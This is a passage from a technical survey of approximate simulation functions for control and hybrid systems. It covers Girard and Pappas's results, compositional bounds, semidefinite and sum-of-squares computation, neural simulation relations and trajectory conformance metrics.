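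A small one-step error therefore does not imply approximate simulation. Something must also keep old differences from growing. Either the dynamics contract them, as with a = 0.5, or T2 corrects them through its answers. For example, give T2 an input of its own:

T2: z+ = 1.1z + v, with v between −0.2 and 0.2.

T2 can now respond with v = w + 0.1·(x − z). The w term cancels the disturbance and the 0.1·(x − z) term cancels the growth, so the difference stays constant. This response is within T2's range as long as |x − z| is at most 1. If the difference is larger, T1 can make it grow faster than T2 can correct it. The simulation function is therefore |x − z| when |x − z| is at most 1, and infinity otherwise. If T2's range were only −0.1 to 0.1, it could match w but could not always offset the growth as well, so only pairs of equal states would have a finite value.

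In control problems, a designer can often make such corrections through feedback. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (2024) uses functions that bound how the distance between two trajectories changes under a given control law. If the factor in that bound is below 1, suitable feedback makes trajectories from all initial conditions converge to a common reference trajectory.

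Outputs can also stay close when a system is unstable, if the substitute copies the unstable part exactly. Suppose T1 has variables p and q, with p+ = 1.1p and q+ = 0.5q + w, and its output is p + q. Let T2 keep only the unstable variable, with z+ = 1.1z and output z. If z starts equal to p, it stays equal, and the output gap is |q|. The function that equals max(|q|, 0.2) when z = p, and infinity otherwise, is a simulation function. *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems* proves more generally that two linear systems with bounded disturbances and bounded initial sets are approximately bisimilar if their unstable parts are exactly bisimilar.

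Girard and Pappas apply this to a ten-variable system with a four-dimensional unstable part. The unstable part alone approximated the system too coarsely to prove it safe. Adding the two stable directions that decay most slowly gave a six-dimensional system that was accurate enough.

Requiring an exact match brings back the weakness of exact simulation, though only for the unstable part. If the true factor for p were 1.1001, z would drift away from p without limit. A reduced model with the same unstable part as the full model can therefore be guaranteed to stay close to the full model, but the guarantee may not hold for the physical system, whose growth rate may be slightly different.

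For stable linear systems, by contrast, a simulation function is almost too easy to find. Girard and Pappas prove that any two such systems with bounded disturbances and bounded initial sets are approximately bisimilar with some finite precision, as long as their outputs have the same dimension. This holds even if one system models a furnace and the other a pendulum.

### Putting components together

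Engineers usually build large models from components, and would rather find a simulation function for each component than one for the whole model. In the simplest case, the components run side by side and share only their labels, like machines that all move for the same duration but do not otherwise affect each other. Let VA be a simulation function for component A and its substitute, and VB one for component B and its substitute. When the combined system moves, each substitute can match its component's move without increasing the value of its simulation function. The two matching moves have the same label, so together they form a move of the combined substitute.

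How to combine the functions depends on how the application measures the combined output gap. If the combined gap is the larger of the two separate gaps, max(VA, VB) is a simulation function. If it is their sum, VA + VB is one, and if it is the Euclidean distance, the square root of VA² + VB² is one. For ten copies of the scalar pair, each with precision 0.2, these rules give overall precisions of 0.2, 2 and about 0.63.

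Components that feed each other are harder, because an error in one becomes an input error in the other. Girard (2007), in *A Composition Theorem for Bisimulation Functions*, treats two subsystems, each of which receives the other's state as an input. His functions compare two trajectories x and y of the same subsystem, under inputs u and v. The function V must be at least |x − y|, and its rate of change must satisfy

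rate of V ≤ −λV + γ·|u − v|.

λ > 0 is the rate at which existing differences between the states decay, and γ is how strongly a difference in the inputs creates new ones. When the inputs are equal, the two trajectories converge, which control engineers call incremental stability. If the inputs never differ by more than δ, the difference between the states eventually falls to about γδ/λ or less.

Let V1 and V2 be such functions for the two subsystems, with constants λ1, γ1 and λ2, γ2. Girard's theorem states that a weighted sum α1·V1 + α2·V2 is a function of the same kind for the whole system whenever

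γ1·γ2 / (λ1·λ2) < 1.

The weighted sum must decrease despite the coupling. The first subsystem reduces it by α1·λ1·V1 per unit time, while the coupling into the second adds up to α2·γ2·V1. So α1·λ1 must exceed α2·γ2, and likewise α2·λ2 must exceed α1·γ1. Weights that satisfy both inequalities exist exactly when the condition γ1·γ2 < λ1·λ2 holds. Intuitively, the first subsystem multiplies a lasting error by at most γ1/λ1 and the second by at most γ2/λ2, so the condition requires an error to shrink each time it goes around the loop.

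Take two subsystems with a coupling strength c:

x1' = −x1 + 0.5·x2, and x2' = −x2 + c·x1.

Here λ1 = λ2 = 1, γ1 = 0.5 and γ2 = |c|, so the condition is |c| < 2. For c = 1.5, let e1 and e2 be the differences between two trajectories. The plain sum |e1| + |e2| can increase, since it can grow at a rate of up to 0.5·|e1| − 0.5·|e2|. But 1.75·|e1| + |e2| changes at a rate of at most −0.25·|e1| − 0.125·|e2|, so it decreases whenever the trajectories differ.

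The same weights help when a substitute replaces each subsystem, although the coupling magnifies the errors. Suppose each substitute adds an error of up to 0.1 to the rate of change. If the other subsystem's state were always correct, each gap would stay below 0.1. With c = 1.5, the gaps stay bounded but can grow to 0.6 in the first subsystem and 1.0 in the second. Testing the substitutes separately could therefore underestimate the gaps by a factor of six in the first subsystem and ten in the second.

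For c = 3 the condition fails, and the coupled system is unstable, although each subsystem is stable on its own. For c = −3 the condition also fails, but the coupled system is stable because each round trip reverses the sign of an error. The function √(6·e1² + e2²) is at least the distance between the two trajectories, and it always decreases. Girard's condition still fails because γ measures only the strength of a coupling, not its sign. Anyone who relies on the condition may therefore reject a safe combination, but will never accept one whose errors grow without limit.

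Later work describes the coupling in more detail using dissipativity theory. This theory treats a system as storing and exchanging a kind of energy, and can account for the signs of exchanged signals as well as their size. *From dissipativity theory to compositional synthesis of symbolic models* (2017) gives each component a storage function, which serves as V for a component that exchanges signals with its neighbours. For a system with no such internal signals, storage functions and simulation functions are the same.

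## How simulation functions are computed and learned

The simulation functions in the previous section came from inspecting systems with one or two variables. For larger systems, engineers choose the form of V and use a computer to search for coefficients that meet the conditions. The form determines how large a system the search can handle and how tight a precision it can find.

### Quadratic functions for stable linear systems

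Take two linear systems without disturbances:

x1' = A1·x1 with output C1·x1, and x2' = A2·x2 with output C2·x2.

The states x1 and x2 are now vectors, and the A's and C's are matrices. Girard and Pappas stack both states into one vector x = (x1, x2). The joint system is x' = Ax, where A has A1 and A2 as diagonal blocks. The output gap is the length of the vector Cx, where C = [C1 −C2]. They look for a function of the form

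V(x) = √(xᵀMx),

where M is a symmetric matrix of unknown numbers. The expression xᵀMx is a weighted sum of squares and products of the state variables, and the entries of M determine the weights. V is a simulation function if

1. M ≥ CᵀC, and
2. AᵀM + MA ≤ 0.

For symmetric matrices, P ≥ Q means that xᵀPx ≥ xᵀQx for every vector x. Since xᵀCᵀCx is the square of the output gap, the first inequality makes V at least as large as the gap. The second keeps V from increasing, because xᵀMx changes at the rate xᵀ(AᵀM + MA)x as the two systems run.

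Both conditions are linear matrix inequalities, meaning the unknown entries of M appear only to the first power. If two matrices satisfy them, so does their average. The solutions therefore form a convex set, which the standard technique of semidefinite programming can search without getting stuck in a local optimum.

The two decaying signals x1' = −x1 and x2' = −1.001·x2 show what the search does. Write e = x1 − x2. The simplest candidate, M = CᵀC, gives V = |e|. This satisfies the first inequality but not the second, because two equal signals drift apart. Adding a small term c·x2² under the root gives a quantity that changes at the rate

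−2e² + 0.002·e·x2 − 2.002·c·x2².

This is never positive if c is at least 0.00000025, so V = √(e² + (0.0005·x2)²) is a simulation function. If both signals start at one volt, V bounds their gap by half a millivolt. The function in the previous section gave a bound of one millivolt, and the actual peak gap is about 0.37 millivolts.

Such a matrix M exists for any two stable linear systems without disturbances, and the proof of Girard and Pappas includes a recipe for finding it. Write M = CᵀC + N, so that the first inequality becomes N ≥ 0. Then choose a matrix Q that is at least 0 and at least AᵀCᵀC + CᵀCA, and solve

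AᵀN + NA = −Q.

This is a Lyapunov equation. For a stable system it has exactly one solution, which satisfies N ≥ 0. Solving it takes only linear algebra and is much faster than semidefinite programming. But the method allows any suitable Q, and a poor choice gives a loose bound. An optimiser can instead search for the M that gives the smallest V on the initial states.

Control engineers already had methods for reducing linear models and bounding the resulting error. Girard and Pappas point out that those bounds usually assume the system starts at rest and limit the total squared error over time. A bound on that total can still allow a short spike that reaches an unsafe output. A simulation function bounds the error at each instant and accounts for the initial states.

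### Adding disturbances

If T1 has a disturbance that T2 cannot match, V needs a constant floor, like the 0.2 in the previous section's scalar example. With a floor α, it becomes

V(x) = max(α, √(xᵀMx)).

Let W stand for the quadratic part √(xᵀMx). The inequality M ≥ CᵀC stays as it was, and the second one becomes stricter:

AᵀM + MA + 2λM ≤ 0, for some λ > 0.

Without disturbances, W now shrinks at a rate of at least λW. The floor α then has to be large enough for this shrinkage to outweigh the disturbances. Let B1u1 and B2u2 be what the disturbances of T1 and T2 add to the rate of change of the stacked state x. The condition is

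α ≥ (1/λ) · max over x with xᵀMx = 1 of ( max over u1 of ( min over u2 of xᵀM(B1u1 + B2u2) ) ).

The maximum on the right is the fastest rate at which T1 can increase W if T2 responds as well as possible. When W is above α, its decay outweighs any increase T1 can cause. When W is below α, V stays at α. For a bisimulation function, the same condition must also hold with u1 and u2 swapped.

Girard and Pappas illustrate this with x1' = −x1 + u1, where u1 lies between 0 and 1, and the substitute x2' = −x2. M = CᵀC works with λ = 1, and the condition gives α = 1. α cannot be smaller, because a constant u1 = 1 drives x1 towards 1 while x2 tends to 0. A better substitute would be x2' = −x2 + 0.5, which reduces α to 0.5 because x2 then tends to the middle of x1's long-run range.

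In practice, the computation has two stages. First, a solver finds M from the matrix inequalities for a fixed λ, and the user can repeat this for several values of λ. The second stage is the optimisation for α, which can be hard to solve exactly, but any overestimate of α is still valid.

A crude overestimate can make the precision bound much looser, though. The simplest one maximizes over both u1 and u2, ignoring that T2 can choose u2 to reduce the gap. Suppose each system follows x' = −x + w, with its own disturbance w between −0.1 and 0.1. T2 can match T1's disturbance, so the exact condition gives α = 0, while the crude one gives 0.2.

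### Copying the unstable part

As the previous section showed, unstable systems can still have a simulation function if their unstable parts match exactly. To find one, Girard and Pappas split each system into an unstable and a stable part. They look for a set of pairs of unstable states that meets three requirements:

- the unstable parts contribute equally to the outputs;
- the dynamics without disturbances lead from pairs in the set to other pairs in the set;
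- for every disturbance in one system, the other has a disturbance that keeps the pair in the set.

This is an exact bisimulation between the unstable parts. V is infinite outside the set and depends only on the stable parts inside it. There, the method above applies, except that T2's input u2 must keep the unstable parts matched, and only the remaining freedom in choosing u2 can reduce the stable error.

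For example, let T1 have p' = p + u and q' = −q + u, with u between −0.1 and 0.1 and output p + q. Let T2 be z' = z + v with output z and the same range for v. Here v must equal u, or z will drift away from p forever. T2 therefore cannot compensate for q, which can approach 0.1, so the precision is 0.1.

The simplest way to meet the three requirements is to copy the unstable part of T1 into the substitute unchanged.

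### From a hundred variables to ten

Girard and Pappas tested this approach in 2007 on a linear system with 100 variables, no disturbances and a bounded set of initial states. Its unstable part had six dimensions, and they chose the dynamics of the other 94 at random. The task was to show that the outputs never enter a disc-shaped unsafe set.

Computing the reachable set of the full system directly took 51 seconds on a 700 MHz Pentium 3 and showed that the system was safe. The method represents sets as zonotopes, a kind of polytope that takes little computation to transform under linear dynamics. Computing the reachable set of the unstable part alone, a model with six variables, took less than one second. But this model was too coarse to settle whether the full system was safe, because its reachable set came closer than ε to the unsafe disc.

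The second substitute had ten variables. It kept the six unstable directions and the four stable ones that decay most slowly. The computation took about four seconds and proved the full system safe. The times for both small models include computing the reachable set, the simulation function and the precision, so the whole proof took less than a tenth as long as the direct method.

Fast-decaying directions are the natural ones to discard because they contribute to the output only briefly, though one can still matter if it starts with a large value or strongly affects the output. Since the 94 stable directions were random, we cannot infer from the experiment how much smaller a typical engineering model can become.

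Girard and Pappas conclude from the failed attempt with six variables that a system with a large safety margin is easier to verify, because it tolerates a coarser approximation. The smaller model might have been enough if the reachable set had been further from the unsafe disc. Girard and Pappas's group later implemented these steps for linear systems in a MATLAB toolbox called MATISSE.

### Polynomial systems and sums of squares

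Girard and Pappas also extended the method to nonlinear systems without disturbances. A quadratic V may not exist for these systems, so a common choice is V = √q, where q is a polynomial in the variables of both systems. Two polynomials must then never be negative: q minus the squared output gap, and the rate at which q decreases.

Deciding whether a polynomial in many variables is ever negative is hard in general. Sum-of-squares programming instead checks whether the polynomial is a sum of squares of other polynomials, which is easier and guarantees that it is never negative. Finding the squares is again a semidefinite program, so a solver can search for them and the coefficients of q at the same time.

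For example, let T1 be x' = −x − x³, and let T2 be its linear approximation z' = −z. A suitable polynomial is

q = (x − z)² + x⁴/8.

It exceeds the squared gap by x⁴/8, which is a square. It decreases at the rate

2·(x − z + x³/2)² + x⁴/2,

which is a sum of squares, so V = √q is a simulation function. If both systems start at 1, it bounds the gap by about 0.35. The actual gap peaks at about 0.13.

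The size of the semidefinite program limits the sum-of-squares method. To write a polynomial of degree 6 as a sum of squares, the solver needs a matrix with one row for each monomial of degree 3 or less. The matrix has 10 rows for two variables, 286 for ten and 1,771 for twenty. For a hundred variables it would have 176,851 rows, while the quadratic method needs 100. The variables of both systems count, so comparing two ten-variable models involves twenty variables.

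The method can also miss functions that exist, because some polynomials that are never negative, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are not sums of squares. A failed search therefore does not prove that no function exists, and a search at a higher degree may succeed. Disturbances make the search harder because T2's answer is then also unknown. If the answer is a polynomial too, its coefficients multiply those of q, and the problem is no longer linear in the unknowns. Engineers often alternate between improving q with the answer fixed and improving the answer with q fixed, but this can stop before it finds a solution.

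### Training networks on sampled pairs

All of these methods need equations for both systems. Nadali, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations*, use samples instead. They want to take a controller that already works on one system, the source (T1 here), and use it on a different system, the target (T2). Everything the controller achieves may never have been written down, so instead of transferring a particular specification, they keep the target's outputs within ε of the source's, whatever the source does.

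The method trains two neural networks, K and V. The interface K takes the states of both systems and the source's input, and returns an input for the target. V is a classifier with values between 0 and 1, and a pair of states belongs to the relation if V is at least 0.5 and the outputs are within ε. Unlike the functions above, V is high for related states and does not bound the output gap. Nadali and colleagues chose a classifier because training with the usual definition was numerically unstable.

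To create training data, they cover all pairs of states whose outputs are within ε with a grid of small cubes and take the centre of each cube as a sample. They also sample the source's inputs. Training alternates between the two networks until the samples satisfy the following conditions, where η and γ are safety margins:

1. Every sampled initial state of the source has a sampled initial state of the target for which V is at least 0.5 + η.
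2. If the outputs after the next step differ by less than ε − γ, V is at least 0.5 + η. Otherwise V is below 0.5 − η.
3. If V is at least 0.5 + η at a pair, it is at least η higher at the pair that follows.

These conditions cover only the samples, so Nadali and colleagues use Lipschitz constants to extend them to all states. If V has Lipschitz constant L, its values at two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. Every point in a cube of width w is within w/2 of the centre, where distance is the largest difference in any variable. So if V is at least 0.5 + η at the centre and L·w/2 is at most η, V is at least 0.5 everywhere in the cube. Two similar inequalities cover the outputs after the next step and the value of V there. The inequalities together form the validity condition. If it holds when training ends, the relation is an ε-approximate simulation relation and needs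 no separate verification.

In the first case study, a vehicle model follows another vehicle model with ε = 0.02. The cubes are 0.002 wide, which gives 50 million samples. The trained V has a Lipschitz constant of 23, so it varies by at most 0.023 between the centre of a cube and its edge, far less than the margin η = 0.3. Training took 20 minutes on one graphics card. The second study uses a double inverted pendulum with ε = 0.05, a cube width of 0.015 and 1.5 million samples. Training took 12 hours, and V varies by at most 0.09975 between the centre of a cube and its edge, just below the margin of 0.1.

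Condition 3 cannot hold as printed, because V would have to rise by at least η at every step but can never exceed 1. With the vehicle's margin of η = 0.3, a pair with V = 0.8 would need a successor with V of at least 1.1. Training only pushes the successor's value towards 1, so the intended condition is probably that the successor's value is also at least 0.5 + η. The proof still works with this change if one of the validity inequalities is made twice as strict. The vehicle's published numbers satisfy the stricter inequality, but the pendulum's satisfy it only if the Lipschitz constant of its dynamics is barely above 1, which is doubtful for a system that is unstable when upright.

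In the vehicle study, the interface has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.00008, so changing the source's input by 1 changes the target's input by less than 0.0001. If this figure describes the interface as used, the target receives almost the same input whatever the source does, and the study provides little evidence about whether a learned interface can steer the target.

Condition 2 also restricts which systems the method can handle, because it puts a pair into the relation whenever the outputs will be close one step later, even if they drift apart after that. Two cars side by side at different speeds are such a pair. Unless the interface can correct the speed difference in time, no network can satisfy both conditions 2 and 3, so training fails to converge even though a valid relation may exist. Nadali and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a failure to converge does not show that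 no relation exists.

### What the samples require

The method of Nadali and colleagues needs simulators of the source and the target, but not their equations. It has to place both systems in any sampled pair of states, apply any sampled input and read off the next outputs. Repeating this 50 million times is feasible in a simulator but not on a physical vehicle. The source's simulator must also keep running after training, because the interface uses the source's current state.

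The proof also assumes known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the outputs. If they are unknown, Nadali and colleagues suggest estimating them from samples. But a finite set of samples may miss the steepest change, and an underestimated constant can make the validity condition appear to hold when it does not.

The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 100 million points for four variables and a trillion for six. Only pairs with close outputs need to be sampled, which lowers the total, but it still grows exponentially. Nadali and colleagues propose reducing the number of samples by using known properties of the systems, such as monotonicity, where a larger initial state always leads to a larger later state. *Stochastic Neural Simulation Relations for Control Transfer* (Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2025) extends the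 approach to stochastic systems.

### Learning the gap between a model and a simulator

A certificate trained on a simulator applies to the physical machine only as far as the simulator matches it. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, address a related mismatch between the simple equations used to design a controller and a detailed simulator that stands in for the real machine. They train a network γ(x, u) to bound the difference between the two models' states after one step when both start from state x under input u. Earlier work built this bound from functions chosen in advance, so a poor choice gave a loose bound.

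As before, the training data come from a grid of states and inputs, and Lipschitz constants extend the bound to the points in between. Both the true difference and the learned bound can change between a grid point and its neighbours, so Sangeerth and Jagtap add the largest possible change of each to γ to make the sum valid everywhere.

Their first example is a robot with Mecanum wheels, which can move in any direction without turning. In the equations, its position along each axis changes by 0.3·u per step, where the speed u lies between −1 and 1. The detailed model runs in the robot simulator Gazebo. On the samples, the learned bound on the difference is at most 0.11 along one axis and 0.08 along the other. Collecting the data and training took about a day and a half.

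The correction for points between the samples is larger than the learned bound. The network's Lipschitz constant of 10 and the grid spacings of 0.01 for states and 0.014 for inputs together contribute 0.17. The other Lipschitz constants, all close to 1, add about 0.02. The guaranteed bound along the first axis can therefore reach about 0.31, slightly more than the robot can travel in one step at full speed. A finer grid would reduce the correction but require more samples.

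Even a tight bound of this kind is not yet a simulation function, because it limits only the one-step error, which can accumulate. Errors in the robot's position persist, as in the systems with factor 1 in the previous section. If the robot moved 0.11 further in the simulator than in the equations at every step, the two positions would after 28 steps differ by more than 3, the full width of the region in the study.

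An interface can stop this growth. Let z be the position in the equations and x the robot's position in the simulator. If the equations use speed u, the robot can use u − (x − z)/0.3, which cancels the existing error in one step and leaves only the error added during that step. If that added error is at most 0.11, two systems that start at the same position always stay within 0.11 of each other. The correction uses up to 0.37 of the robot's speed, which leaves 0.63 for the plan made with the equations.

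This no longer works with the guaranteed bound of 0.31. If the simulator deviated by that amount in the same direction at every step, the robot could not make up the difference even at full speed. Sangeerth and Jagtap treat the deviation as a disturbance and design a controller that meets its specification for any disturbance within the bound, so they do not need the two positions to stay together.

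## Hybrid systems: mode switches, resets and jump times

So far, each system has followed one set of equations. A hybrid system such as the thermostat follows different equations in each mode, and a jump between modes can turn a small gap into a large one. We therefore need conditions on the jumps as well as a simulation function for each mode. Girard and colleagues derived these conditions for systems that share the same modes.

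### One bound for each mode

Let T1 and T2 be hybrid systems with the same modes and the same possible jumps between modes. The output of a state now includes its mode, and outputs in different modes count as infinitely far apart, so T2 must always be in the same mode as T1. Each mode has an invariant, the set of states in which the system may remain in that mode.

For every mode m, choose a simulation function Vm for the flows of the two systems in that mode, and a positive number βm. Call two states x1 and x2 matched in mode m if Vm(x1, x2) ≤ βm. The theorem has four conditions:

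1. Invariants: if T1 may stay in mode m at x1, T2 may stay there at every state matched with x1.
2. Guards: if T1 may jump from m to n at x1, T2 may make the same jump from every state matched with x1.
3. Resets: when matched states jump from m to n, T2 can answer every state that T1's reset allows with a state that is matched with it in mode n.
4. Initial states: every initial state of T1 in mode m is matched with some initial state of T2 in mode m.

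If all four hold, the pairs of matched states form an approximate simulation relation, and its precision ε is the largest of the β's.

The proof follows a trajectory of T1 through its flows and jumps. While T1 flows within a mode, T2 can flow so that Vm does not increase, and condition 1 ensures that T2 never has to leave the mode early. When T1 jumps, condition 2 lets T2 jump at the same moment, and condition 3 ensures that the new states are matched again.

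In practice, engineers simplify the equations in each mode, compute the simulation functions and the β's, and widen the guards and invariants of T2 until conditions 1 and 2 hold. For example, if a simplified thermostat model has a bound of 0.5 degrees in both modes, it must allow the heater to turn on at temperatures up to 19.5 degrees instead of 19, turn off from 20.5 instead of 21, and stay off down to 17.5 instead of 18.

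Widening the guards gives T2 behaviour that T1 does not have. With a bound of 1 degree, the two guards would meet at 20 degrees, and the simplified heater could switch on and off there any number of times without time passing. T2 would still approximately simulate T1, but it would be a poor model for counting how often the heater switches.

### How errors pass through resets

The β's depend on each other through condition 3, which in full is

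βn ≥ max over matched x1, x2 with x1 in the guard of ( max over T1's resets x1′ of ( min over T2's resets x2′ of Vn(x1′, x2′) ) ).

The error bound in the mode after a jump must cover any error the reset can produce from errors within the previous mode's bound. If the modes form a cycle, a mode's bound can depend on itself.

Suppose there are two modes, A and B, and both use the function max(|x1 − x2|, 0.2). Jumps can happen in any state. The jump from A to B doubles the state, and the jump back leaves it unchanged. Condition 3 then requires βB ≥ 2βA and βA ≥ βB, which no positive numbers satisfy. If the jump back halves the state instead, βA = 0.2 and βB = 0.4 work.

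Girard and colleagues identify three cases in which suitable bounds always exist and can be computed:

- The modes form no cycle, as in a rocket that drops its stages in a fixed order. The initial states determine the first bound, and each later bound follows from the earlier ones and from any initial states in its own mode.
- The resets forget the state, so that the state after a jump does not depend on the state before it. Errors from earlier modes then disappear at each jump, and each bound can be computed separately.
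- The resets are contracting, which means that a jump never increases the simulation function. One bound, computed from the initial states, then serves for all modes. The thermostat is of this kind if the same function works in both modes, because switching the heater leaves the temperature unchanged.

Outside these cases the conditions can fail even when the true error stays small, because the theorem uses only the fact that Vm does not increase during a flow. Suppose that in the doubling example the gap shrinks by 63% per second and every visit to a mode lasts at least a second. The gap then shrinks by more than half between doublings, which more than offsets each doubling, but the conditions still have no solution. Adding a clock to the state and letting Vm depend on it can account for this shrinkage.

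### A robot that stays in a ring

Girard and colleagues tested the theorem on a robot that moves in a plane. A controller with six modes chooses one of six velocities, all with a speed of 0.2, and a second controller turns the chosen velocity into accelerations. The full model has six continuous variables, two each for the robot's position, its velocity and a reference point w that moves at exactly the chosen velocity. The simplified model has only a position y2, which also moves at the chosen velocity.

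With y for the robot's position and y' for its velocity, the simulation function is

V = max( √(|y − w|² + 100·|y − w + 2y'|²), 0.4 ) + |w − y2|.

The last term stays constant because w and y2 move together. The square root, W, changes at a rate of at most 0.2 − W/2, so it shrinks whenever it is above 0.4. The precision is therefore 0.4, twice the robot's speed. This is nearly the best possible, since a robot that keeps one velocity for a long time ends up about 0.396 behind w.

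The same function works in all six modes and the jumps leave the state unchanged, so this is a case of contracting resets, with a bound of 0.4 in every mode. The robot starts at rest, between 4 and 6 units from the origin. Girard and colleagues could not compute the reachable set of the full model because the computation did not terminate, and they stopped it after a fixed number of iterations. They could compute the reachable set of the simplified model exactly. Every position the robot can reach lies within 0.4 of that set, which proves that the robot always stays in an annulus around the origin.

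The full computation could not have proved this without terminating, because each iteration covers only finitely many more jumps. The simplified model overestimates the reachable set by more in some places than in others, because its widened guards allow turns that the robot never makes.

The theorem simplifies only the continuous part of a hybrid system. T2 cannot merge two modes or leave one out, and it must jump exactly when T1 does. Girard and colleagues left approximating the jumps to future work, apart from earlier results on systems whose jumps are purely random. Shared jump times remain a common assumption. *Interconnection-based Model Reduction for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) assumes that all its systems share one set of jump times, although the state of one system may determine those times.

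### Two balls dropped from nearly the same height

Two hybrid systems that start close together can have very different outputs for a short time if they jump at different times. Take a bouncing ball whose state and output are both its height and velocity. The guard is height zero with the ball moving down, and the reset multiplies the velocity by −0.8. If one ball falls from rest at 1.00 m and another from 1.02 m, with gravity at 9.8 m/s², the first lands after 0.4518 seconds and the second about 4.5 milliseconds later. Between the two landings, the first ball is moving up at about 3.5 m/s while the second is still falling at 4.4 m/s, so their velocities differ by about 8 m/s.

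| Bounce | First ball lands at | Second ball lands later by | Velocity gap when the first ball has just bounced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.452 s | 4.5 ms | 8.0 m/s |
| 2 | 1.175 s | 11.7 ms | 6.3 m/s |
| 3 | 1.753 s | 17.4 ms | 5.0 m/s |
| 10 | 3.581 s | 35.6 ms | 0.7 m/s |

Each flight is shorter than the last, and the first ball completes infinitely many bounces in 4.07 seconds, which is known as Zeno behaviour. The second ball finishes bouncing 40 milliseconds later.

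Girard and colleagues give jumps their own label, so the second ball would have to match the first ball's bounce with a bounce. The second ball is 2 cm above the floor when the first bounces, so it cannot bounce then and does not approximately simulate the first ball with any precision, however large. If the labels recorded only elapsed time and a single move could include bounces, the precision would be about 8 m/s, nearly twice either ball's top speed. If the output were the height alone, the two balls' outputs would always differ by less than 5 cm.

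The theorem can still relate the first ball to a looser model. Let T2 be a ball that starts at 1.02 m and may bounce anywhere within 2 cm of the floor, above or below it. T2 can bounce whenever the first ball does, so the velocities stay equal, the heights stay 2 cm apart, and the precision is 0.02. T2 is useful for safety because every trajectory of the first ball stays within 0.02 of some trajectory of T2. But this does not bound the distance between two real balls, since a real ball cannot bounce in mid-air.

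A trajectory that just misses a guard causes a different problem. Two pucks slide towards the edge of a table one metre away, and friction slows them by 1 m/s every second. The first starts at 1.41 m/s and stops 6 mm before the edge. The second starts at 1.42 m/s, reaches the edge at 0.13 m/s and falls. Half a second later it is more than a metre below the first. A small shift in time can align the bounces of the two balls, but no shift can align the motions of the two pucks, because the first puck never falls.

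Widening the guard lets T2 either fall or stay on the table when it is close to the edge. T2 can then follow either a puck that falls or one that narrowly stays on, but it doesn't show whether a particular puck falls.

### Tolerance in the length of a move

Several researchers have added a tolerance in time, which helps with the balls but not with the pucks. One way to do this is to treat durations as labels and use the tolerance on labels that Julius and colleagues allow. Here τ denotes the largest allowed difference in duration.

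This works for the two balls. The second ball's motion is a scaled copy of the first's, with every height 2% larger and every velocity and duration about 1% larger. Whenever the first ball flows, the second can match it by flowing for 1% longer. The longest flight lasts 0.72 seconds, so τ = 7.2 ms is enough. The outputs of matched states differ by at most 0.02 m in height and 0.044 m/s in velocity, and each bounce of one ball is matched with a bounce of the other.

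The reachable outputs still lie within ε of each other for any τ, so a safety proof carries over unchanged. Julius and colleagues also state a converse, that the relation holds with unlimited τ if the reachable sets are within ε, but this cannot be true in general. A system that rises from 0 towards 2 and one that falls from 2 towards 0 reach almost the same outputs, but their initial outputs are 2 apart, so their initial states cannot be paired.

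The weakness of this approach is that τ applies to each move separately, so timing differences can add up. *Quantitative Timed Simulation Functions and Refinement Metrics for Timed Systems* (Chatterjee and Prabhu, 2012) gives an example in which one system moves every time unit and another every two units. Each pair of matched moves differs by only one unit in length, but the n-th moves happen n units apart. The balls stay close in time only because their flights shorten so quickly that the differences add up to just 40 milliseconds.

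Chatterjee and Prabhu therefore measure time from the start of the run. Their simulation distances measure the largest timing mismatch, the largest after an initial period, or the long-run average. They compute all three for timed automata to any desired accuracy. They discard Zeno runs as modelling artefacts, since time cannot stop in a physical system, so their distances would ignore the bouncing ball's infinite series of bounces. They also require matched observations to be equal, which suits symbols better than heights and velocities.

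### Comparing whole trajectories

Engineers often have no equations for one of the systems, because it is a physical device or a component from another company. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, compare recorded trajectories instead. They index each output by the time t and by the number of jumps j so far. As *Towards an Approximate Conformance Relation for Hybrid I/O Automata* (2016) restates the definition, two trajectories are (τ, ε)-close, up to a chosen test duration and number of jumps, if every output of either one has a counterpart in the other that

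- comes after the same number of jumps,
- occurs at most τ earlier or later, and
- differs from it by at most ε.

The two balls are close with τ = 41 ms and ε = 0.045, because the definition compares the n-th flight of one with the n-th flight of the other. Here τ limits the total drift, unlike a tolerance on each move.

The jump count can also cause trouble. If an implementation makes one extra jump that changes nothing, such as switching to a mode with identical equations, every later output has the wrong jump count. The definition also doesn't distinguish between kinds of jumps, so opening a valve can match closing one if the outputs stay close.

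A definition of closeness that doesn't count jumps does not preserve the order of events. Suppose one signal goes from 0 to 1 for 50 milliseconds, then to 2 for 50 milliseconds, and back to 0, while another does the same with the 1 and 2 swapped. The signals are close with τ = 50 ms and ε = 0, because each value in one appears in the other at most 50 milliseconds earlier or later. The order could matter a great deal for a machine that must release a brake before it starts a motor.

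The Skorokhod metric keeps the order. A retiming r stretches some parts of the time axis and compresses others without ever running backwards. The distance between trajectories x and y is the smallest value, over all retimings, of

max( sup over t of |r(t) − t|, sup over t of d(x(r(t)), y(t)) ).

The first term measures how much the retiming shifts time, and the second measures the remaining gap between the outputs. Since the formula compares seconds with metres or volts, engineers must first choose a scale for each. For the balls, a retiming that stretches time by 1% until the bounces end leaves a velocity gap of at most 0.044 m/s and shifts time by at most 40 milliseconds.

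Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, use this distance to compare pairs of Simulink models. Their program runs both models on the same input, computes the distance between the outputs, and searches for inputs that increase it. In one case study, two models that differed only in their numerical solver deviated enough to violate a requirement on settling time. Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that if one trajectory meets a specification about values and times, any trajectory close to it meets a version with looser limits.

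Neither method provides the proof that a simulation function does. A search can find a pair of trajectories that are far apart, but it can also miss such a pair. It therefore gives only a lower bound on the distance between the systems, while a safety argument needs an upper bound. Deshmukh and colleagues accept this because they consider simulation functions extremely difficult to find for complex models, and impossible to use when the dynamics of one system are unknown.

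Sampling adds a further problem when the outputs jump. The program of Deshmukh and colleagues samples the outputs and connects the samples with straight lines. To bound the distance between the true trajectories, they add twice the distance between a trajectory and its connected samples. If a velocity jumps by 8 m/s, the connected samples are at least 4 m/s away from it at some point under any retiming, because they form a continuous line. The correction is therefore at least 8 m/s, as large as the gap that the retiming removed. Heights do not jump, so they do not have this problem.

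### From a hybrid model to a program

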